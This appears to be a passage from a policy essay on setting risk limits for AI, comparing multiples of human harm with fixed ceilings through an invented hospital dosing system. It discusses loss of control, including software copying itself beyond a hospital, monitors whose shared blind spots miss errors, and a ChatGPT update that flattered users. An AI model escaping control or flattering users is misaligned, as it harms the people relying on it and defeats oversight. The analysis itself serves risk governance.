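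Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use the same line to illustrate the inconsistency. One system kills ten people every ten years and another kills 100 every 100 years, so each is exactly at the limit. If the two count as a single system with twice the allowance, 2/*N*, accidents with ten or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2. The combined system uses only 55% of its allowance, although neither part has changed. An owner could make both parts 1.8 times as dangerous and still pass.

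Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm, weighting each accident by how bad it is. HSE's guidance for chemical sites moved in this direction by preferring plain expected deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. But 8,000 separate deaths a year and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year give the same number of expected deaths.

A weighted average can count a chance of extinction as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. The American reactor committee's 1980 formula, which raised the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, would count it as 96 times worse. The formula would also give the same total however an owner grouped the plants. But the power is hard to choose, because 1.1 would make the extinction risk about ten times worse and 1.5 about 90,000 times worse.

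### When every copy makes the same mistake

Large accidents matter more for AI than for the people it replaces, because copies of one model tend to fail together. Suppose people do a task a million times a day and make a serious mistake once in a million attempts. Their mistakes are independent, so there is about one a day and hardly ever more than five. Now suppose copies of a single model do the same work perfectly on most days. On one day in 10,000, a faulty update or an unusual event makes them fail 1% of the time, which produces 10,000 serious mistakes. The average is still one a day:

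1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1.

The model exactly matches the human baseline, but about once every 27 years it causes a disaster that the people would never cause. The correlation between any two of its tasks is only 0.01. For *n* tasks that each fail with probability *p* and have a correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

With a million tasks, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 10,000 and the standard deviation by 100.

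Correlated failure also makes test results misleading. The model has an 83% chance of getting through its first five years without a mistake. By the rule of three, those 1.8 billion clean tasks would seem to show a failure rate below 1 in 600 million, when the true average is one in a million. All the tasks on one day count as little more than one observation of what can go wrong, so the tester has little more than about 1,800 observations, one for each day.

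Single software updates have already caused failures at scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company withdrew it within days, but by then it had reached hundreds of millions of conversations, far more than a change in human manners could reach in that time.

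Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them protects less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both papers measured errors on tests, so their results don't show how often models would fail together in use.

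Shared blind spots matter when a company uses one model to check another. Suppose the first model makes a mistake in 1% of cases and the checker misses 1% of mistakes. If these failures are independent, 1 case in 10,000 has an uncaught mistake. If the checker misses half of the first model's mistakes because it has the same blind spots, 1 case in 200 does.

People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. Doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, because they relied on the same assurances that it was safe. AI copies are also easier to correct, since one fix repairs all of them, whereas retraining a profession takes years. A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to 1% of users first, but this doesn't help when somebody discovers how to exploit a flaw that is already in every copy.

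### Dividing a total among developers and years

A regulator who wants to limit total harm has to divide the total somehow, or small additions will each pass the test, as the twenty workshops did. By 1992 HSE had assessed over 5,000 proposals to build near dangerous sites in 15 years, and it recognised that uncontrolled development would eventually have added significantly to the national risk.

One method is to set the limit in proportion to volume. The committee that used Canvey as its yardstick calculated the island's risk per tonne of dangerous cargo and multiplied it by the tonnage at each port. A port with a tenth of Canvey's trade would attract special scrutiny at a tenth of Canvey's risk. Canvey's own risk was the ceiling for any one place, however much it traded. The committee applied the same multiplication to the whole country's trade, but couldn't decide whether risk above the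 resulting figure should count as intolerable.

For AI, the equivalent would be an allowance per billion actions, with a ceiling on the risk of disaster from any one developer. Without the ceiling, shares that grow with volume would amount to a limit per action. To keep total harm constant while use doubled every year, the regulator would have to halve the allowance per action every year, so after ten years each action would need to be about 1,000 times safer.

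Equal shares are simpler. If society accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster and has ten developers, each may contribute 1 in 100,000. But an eleventh developer would either raise the total or reduce everyone's share, and a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. HSE guards against splitting by assessing together everything one company controls at one location. An AI regulator could similarly treat a model, all its copies and every product built on it as a single source.

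Connor reports in *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* HSE's estimate that 20 to 50 modern nuclear reactors would together have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the installations on Canvey. If that chance is 1 in 5,000 per year, each reactor's yearly chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000. A country that built twice as many reactors would need to halve the chance for each one to keep the same total.

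Expected deaths can be added across developers whether or not their systems fail together, but the worst single accident is larger if the systems can fail together. Suppose a regulator forbids any developer to run a system that could kill 50 people in one event, and ten developers each run a system that could kill at most 40. If all ten systems have the same flaw and somebody exploits it everywhere at once, 400 people could die. To catch this, the regulator has to examine the developers together.

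A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster adds up to about 1% over a century, so a society that would accept only a 1 in 1,000 chance per century can budget only about 1 in 100,000 per year. For common harms, a developer that causes fewer injuries than its budget allows could perhaps carry the unused part into the next year. It can't do this with disasters, because a year without one doesn't show that the risk was low.

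Banerjee and Raju's *CENTRY* (November 2026) divides one system's risk budget among its data, hardware and model, and describes how to enforce the shares. A separate monitor has access to the system's inputs and actions, but not its internal workings. It uses this information to estimate the three risks, and if one is too high, it can restrict the data, computing power or model that the system uses.

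Suppose the budgets are three, two and five expected injuries a year, and the monitor estimates the risks at four, one and four (these figures are invented). The total of nine is within the overall budget of ten, but the data's risk of four exceeds its budget of three. Under *CENTRY*, staying within the total is necessary but not sufficient, so the monitor would still step in. The aim is to keep all three parts within their budgets over a chosen period with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the permitted chance of a violation.

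Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the three parts can interact and that the division is a working convention. The guarantee also requires well-calibrated estimates of risks that nobody can observe directly. The monitor can learn from audits and incident reports, but these exist for common failures and hardly at all for disasters. *δ* is also a limit per system and per period. If a regulator allowed a 1% chance of a violation per day and supervised 1,000 such systems, it should expect an average of up to ten violations a day. If the systems were copies of one model, many violations could happen on the same day.

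## What does each kind of limit permit, and can the two be combined?

A regulator's choice between setting a harm budget as a fixed number and setting it as a multiple of human harm can determine whether hospitals may use an AI system at all.

Suppose hospitals let an AI system choose doses for patients on drips, and it makes 100 million decisions a year. (The hospitals and all their figures are invented.) The system is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the doses that doctors might choose, ranked by how quickly patients recover. A regulator is considering two rules. One allows the system at most twice the harm that doctors would do with the same patients, and the other sets a fixed ceiling for each kind of harm.

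| Harm | What doctors would do | Twice that | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose seriously injures a patient | 1,000 a year | 2,000 a year | 5,000 a year |
| One mistake gives a whole ward an overdose | once in 1,000 years | once in 500 years | once in 100 years |
| The hospitals lose control of the system | never | never | 1 in a million per year |

### A harm that doctors cause often

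Doctors seriously injure one patient in every 100,000 decisions. To stay within twice their harm, the quantilizer needs a *q* of at least 0.5, however many decisions it makes. To stay under the fixed ceiling, it needs a *q* of at least the doctors' harm divided by the ceiling, or 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. The multiple is the stricter limit at first, but the fixed ceiling becomes stricter if hospitals use the system enough.

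| Decisions per year | Injuries if doctors decided | Twice that | Fixed ceiling | Smallest *q* that meets both | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | multiple |
| 250 million | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | equal |
| 400 million | 4,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 0.8 | ceiling |
| 600 million | 6,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 | none | ceiling |

Above 500 million decisions, no quantilizer is guaranteed to stay within the ceiling, because even a perfect imitation of doctors would injure more than 5,000 patients. The regulator would have to raise the ceiling, limit the number of decisions, or ask for separate evidence that the system is safer than doctors.

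### A harm that doctors hardly ever cause

Suppose an overdose on a whole ward kills 20 people, and a different AI system would cause one every 200 years. That is five times the doctors' rate, so a limit of twice human harm would forbid the system. The fixed ceiling of once in 100 years would allow it. Now suppose this system would also cut serious injuries from 1,000 a year to 400. The extra ward overdoses would kill

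20/200 − 20/1,000 = 0.08 people a year

on average, while 600 patients a year would escape serious injury. The multiple gives a bad answer here. A regulator could avoid this by applying it to total harm, as the French railway principle GAMAB does, but would then have to decide how many injuries count as one death.

Hospitals can't tell by counting ward overdoses whether a system meets either limit on them. If an AI system injured patients twice as often as doctors do, hospitals would need about 2.3 million decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly eight days' work at this volume. To detect a twofold difference in ward overdoses, they would need 2.3 trillion decisions from each, which would take 23,000 years.

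With *q* at 0.5, a quantilizer causes at most twice the doctors' harm, even if nobody knows how much harm the doctors cause, provided that its base distribution matches what they really do. But guaranteeing the fixed ceiling requires knowing the doctors' rate. If the hospitals have records of two billion decisions without a single ward overdose, the rule of three shows only that doctors cause fewer than one about every seven years, and the ceiling is 15 times stricter than that.

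### A harm with no human record

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that marginal risk works differently for loss of control, where there is no baseline. For example, no human doctor has escaped a hospital's control by copying themselves onto other computers.

A limit of twice human harm would therefore permit no risk at all. Some campaigners want something similar. Jackson and colleagues describe the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone finds unacceptable. But nobody can show that the probability of losing control is exactly zero. A ban is more useful if it covers something an inspector can check, such as whether the dosing system can send files outside the hospital.

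The formula for *q* is dangerously reassuring in this case because its proof assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. If doctors' harm is zero, the formula allows any *q* above zero, so the system may be as selective as its designer likes. It is routine for a doctor to send the dosing software to another hospital, but if the software sent itself there, that could be the start of a disaster. A different *q* wouldn't solve this, so the hospitals would need other safeguards.

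A regulator can at least write down a fixed ceiling for loss of control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats it as a *hazard*, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened already. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−*H*).

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. Meeting the hospitals' ceiling of 1 in a million per year would require a monthly hazard of about 1 in 12 million.

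*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also separates two sources of danger. Each month that a model of a given capability exists adds some risk. Making models more capable adds further risk, which depends on how much more capable they become, not how quickly. A yearly ceiling suits the first source but not the second, because a developer could halve the yearly risk from a set of improvements by spreading them over two years instead of one. The total risk from the improvements would stay the same, so it needs a separate ceiling.

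Estimating the hazard is much harder than converting it. The paper cites a worked example in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability of losing control at 75% over a period of full-speed AI progress. That figure is for the most capable AI, not dosing software, but it is so far above one in a million that the two numbers could hardly describe the same danger.

### When the baseline moves

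People may cause less harm over time. *Automated vehicles* explains that the British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a vehicle only as safe as the 2022 to 2024 average would be nearly three times as dangerous as the 2035 average. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has asked that the EU's safety criteria for automated vehicles take account of recent accident data and "not merely existing" data.

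AI can also raise the baseline risk if developers compare each new model with the most dangerous ones already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether they do this. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft considers how much its models add to what people can already do with other tools, including open-weight models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

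A quantilizer can have this problem even with no competitors. Suppose doctors get used to accepting the AI system's doses, and its designers train the next version on hospital records. The first version could do up to twice the doctors' original harm. The second would be trained on the first version's choices as if they were human behaviour, so it could do up to four times the original harm, and the fifth could do up to 32 times. Each version would still meet a limit of twice the apparent human rate.

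None of this changes how much harm a fixed ceiling permits, but it does change how the ceiling compares with human harm. If doctors became twice as safe, the ceiling of 5,000 injuries would go from five times the harm they cause to ten times.

### The case for a multiple of human harm

Refusing to use an AI system doesn't prevent the harm that people do in its place. At 600 million decisions a year, doctors would seriously injure 6,000 patients. If an AI system would seriously injure 5,500, the fixed ceiling would keep it out of the hospitals, and 500 more patients a year would be seriously injured. A limit set as a multiple of human harm takes those patients into account. British ministers reasoned similarly when they declined to hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver. They expected a higher standard to delay the vehicles and the improvement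 in road safety.

A comparison is also easier to test. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider what an organisation should do before it replaces an existing process with AI. The organisation often can't find out how many mistakes either the process or the AI makes, because the outcomes appear too late or are too expensive to check. People may also assume that a long-standing process is safe. Chen and colleagues argue that measuring the difference between the two is more practical than calculating the absolute risk of each. For example, a hospital could have the AI system and a doctor choose doses for the same patients, then ask experts to examine only the cases where they disagree.

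A serious objection is that people cause some of this harm through bad conduct, which the limit then allows AI to repeat. Suppose 600 of the doctors' 1,000 injuries happen because tired doctors skip a required check of the patient's weight. The AI system doesn't get tired, but under a limit of twice human harm, those skipped checks add 1,200 injuries to its allowance.

The regulator can largely avoid this by using careful doctors as the baseline. They would injure 400 patients, so the limit would fall to 800. The quantilizer's designers could likewise leave out every record in which a doctor skipped the check. British law takes this approach with drivers. But the approach doesn't help with mistakes the whole profession makes. If the standard guideline sets too high a dose for older patients, the most careful doctors will follow it most closely.

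### The case for a fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling doesn't loosen when people or competing AI systems become more dangerous, and it can cover disasters that have never happened. It also lets a company find the cheapest way to stay under it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that this is useful in a fast-changing field, because regulators might otherwise require safety measures that soon become outdated.

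Each developer's marginal risk is a poor way to judge risk when the total could be catastrophic. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out that only three to ten developers lead in AI, depending on how one counts. If they contribute equally and the total chance of human extinction is 10%, each contributes between 1% and about 3%. That is far too high, even though each developer can say that most of the danger comes from the others.

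Critics of fixed ceilings can reply that they sometimes forbid improvements, as the hospital example shows, and that they require estimates nobody can yet make. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, worked out what an estimate would involve for people who misuse AI. For each kind of attack, they calculate

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

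with AI and without it, and add up the differences. They then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. A model that anyone can use on the company's servers counts as 1, one with restricted access counts for less, and an open-weight model may count for more.

Anterola and colleagues produced a worked estimate for cyberattacks, using a figure of about $500 billion a year for the damage without AI. The 90% range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the FBI's count of reported losses in 2024 was only $16.6 billion. A rule that AI may add at most 1% to this damage would therefore allow between $1 billion and $10 billion more, depending on where in the range the true figure lies. A fixed ceiling of $5 billion would avoid that ambiguity, but nobody could detect a $5 billion change in a total this uncertain. The researchers also had to choose many of the other values themselves,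 for illustration. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any number.

There is some evidence that experts' estimates are better than guesses. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before showing the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. But they tested only one person, in a field with many past attacks to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about biological attacks or loss of control. They also point out that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a calculation predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't rise, somebody can look for the error, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to disprove. This only helps with harms frequent enough to show up in yearly figures.

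Every company that releases a model is deciding to accept some level of risk, even if it sets no ceiling.

### Applying the stricter of the two

A regulator can require an AI system to meet both limits. The new United Nations regulation on automated driving already has this form. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. The first condition has no number, so a regulator would have to decide what "unreasonable" means.

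Britain's law limits both the rate of harm and the total. Besides setting the careful and competent standard, it aims to make roads safer than they would have been without self-driving vehicles. Vehicles could meet the standard but fail this aim if they were cheap enough to add a great many journeys.

Requiring both limits protects against growth in use and against a loose ceiling. But at 600 million decisions, it would still bar the dosing system, even though that system injures 500 fewer patients than doctors do. The regulator could instead make the ceiling a trigger for review. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests, for example, that a company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The hospitals would have to show that doctors would do more harm than the system before the regulator could let it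 continue.

### Freezing the multiple

A regulator can also measure human harm once and keep using that figure, as American nuclear regulators in effect did. The limit becomes too lenient if human harm later falls. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes AI developers as choosing between historical standards of this kind and marginal risk.

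The regulator could prevent this by using whichever human rate is lower, the original one or the current one. The limit would then tighten when doctors improved and would never be looser than it was at the start. But designers would lose the certainty of a fixed number.

The table compares the rules at 400 million decisions a year, after doctors have become either twice as safe or twice as dangerous as they were in 2026. It assumes that designers have retrained the quantilizer on current doctors.

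| Rule | Injuries allowed, and smallest *q*, if doctors are twice as safe | Injuries allowed, and smallest *q*, if doctors are twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the current human rate | 4,000; 0.5 | 16,000; 0.5 |
| Fixed ceiling | 5,000; 0.4 | 5,000; none |
| Stricter of those two | 4,000; 0.5 | 5,000; none |
| Twice the 2026 human rate | 8,000; 0.25 | 8,000; 1 |
| Twice the lower human rate | 4,000; 0.5 | 8,000; 1 |

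Where the table shows "none", the designers could still use a quantilizer trained on older records, if they kept them. Doctors in 2026 would have injured 4,000 patients in 400 million decisions, so a quantilizer trained on their choices could meet the ceiling with *q* at 0.8. Its training data would not include drugs introduced since then, so hospitals would have to leave decisions about those drugs to doctors.

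### A multiple for common harms and a ceiling for catastrophes

Another approach is to use each kind of limit where it works best. The regulator must first decide which harms are common enough for a multiple. One possible test is whether the hospitals can collect 100 human cases in a reasonable time, which would be enough to estimate the human rate to within about 20%. Collecting 100 cases would take about five weeks for serious injuries but 100,000 years for ward overdoses. Injuries would therefore have a limit of twice the human rate, while ward overdoses and loss of control would have fixed ceilings.

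If doctors' rates have not changed, the budget at different volumes looks like this:

| Decisions per year | *q* needed for injuries | *q* needed for ward overdoses | Smallest *q* that meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 500 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 800 million | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling on loss of control doesn't appear in the table, because the hospitals must meet it by other means. The figures for ward overdoses also take the doctors' rate as known, but engineers would have to estimate that rate from the chain of failures that could lead to such an overdose, as they do for nuclear reactor accidents.

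This rule lets the system make twice as many decisions as a fixed ceiling on injuries would. It also puts no limit on the total number of injuries, and at a billion decisions it would allow 20,000. That may be acceptable if doctors would otherwise have made all those decisions and injured 10,000 patients. But if half the decisions are for patients who would otherwise never have had a drip, 10,000 of the permitted injuries would not replace any harm caused by doctors. The regulator could apply the multiple only to work the system takes over from doctors, and set a separate ceiling for new work based partly on the benefits of that work.

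### Adding a duty to do better

Neither kind of limit gives operators a reason to improve a system that already meets it. Suppose the dosing system makes 100 million decisions a year and injures 900 patients, well within both limits. If pharmacists checked its most unusual doses, they would prevent 300 of those injuries at a cost of $30 million, or $100,000 each. Neither limit requires the hospitals to pay for these checks. The ALARP duty would, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If avoiding a serious injury is worth $200,000, the hospitals would have to introduce the checks. They could refuse a second set of checks that cost $500 million and prevented ten injuries, at $50 million each.

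An ALARP duty also makes the choice of number less important. The hospitals couldn't excuse skipped weight checks by pointing out that doctors skip them too, because the AI system could make the checks at almost no cost. As precautions become cheaper, the duty requires more of them, even if the regulator never updates the limit.

The duty is much harder to apply to loss of control, because nobody can say how many lives an extra safeguard would save on average. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when the uncertainty is this high. For that kind of harm, the regulator may have to specify the precautions itself, such as keeping the dosing system off the internet and letting any nurse switch it off.
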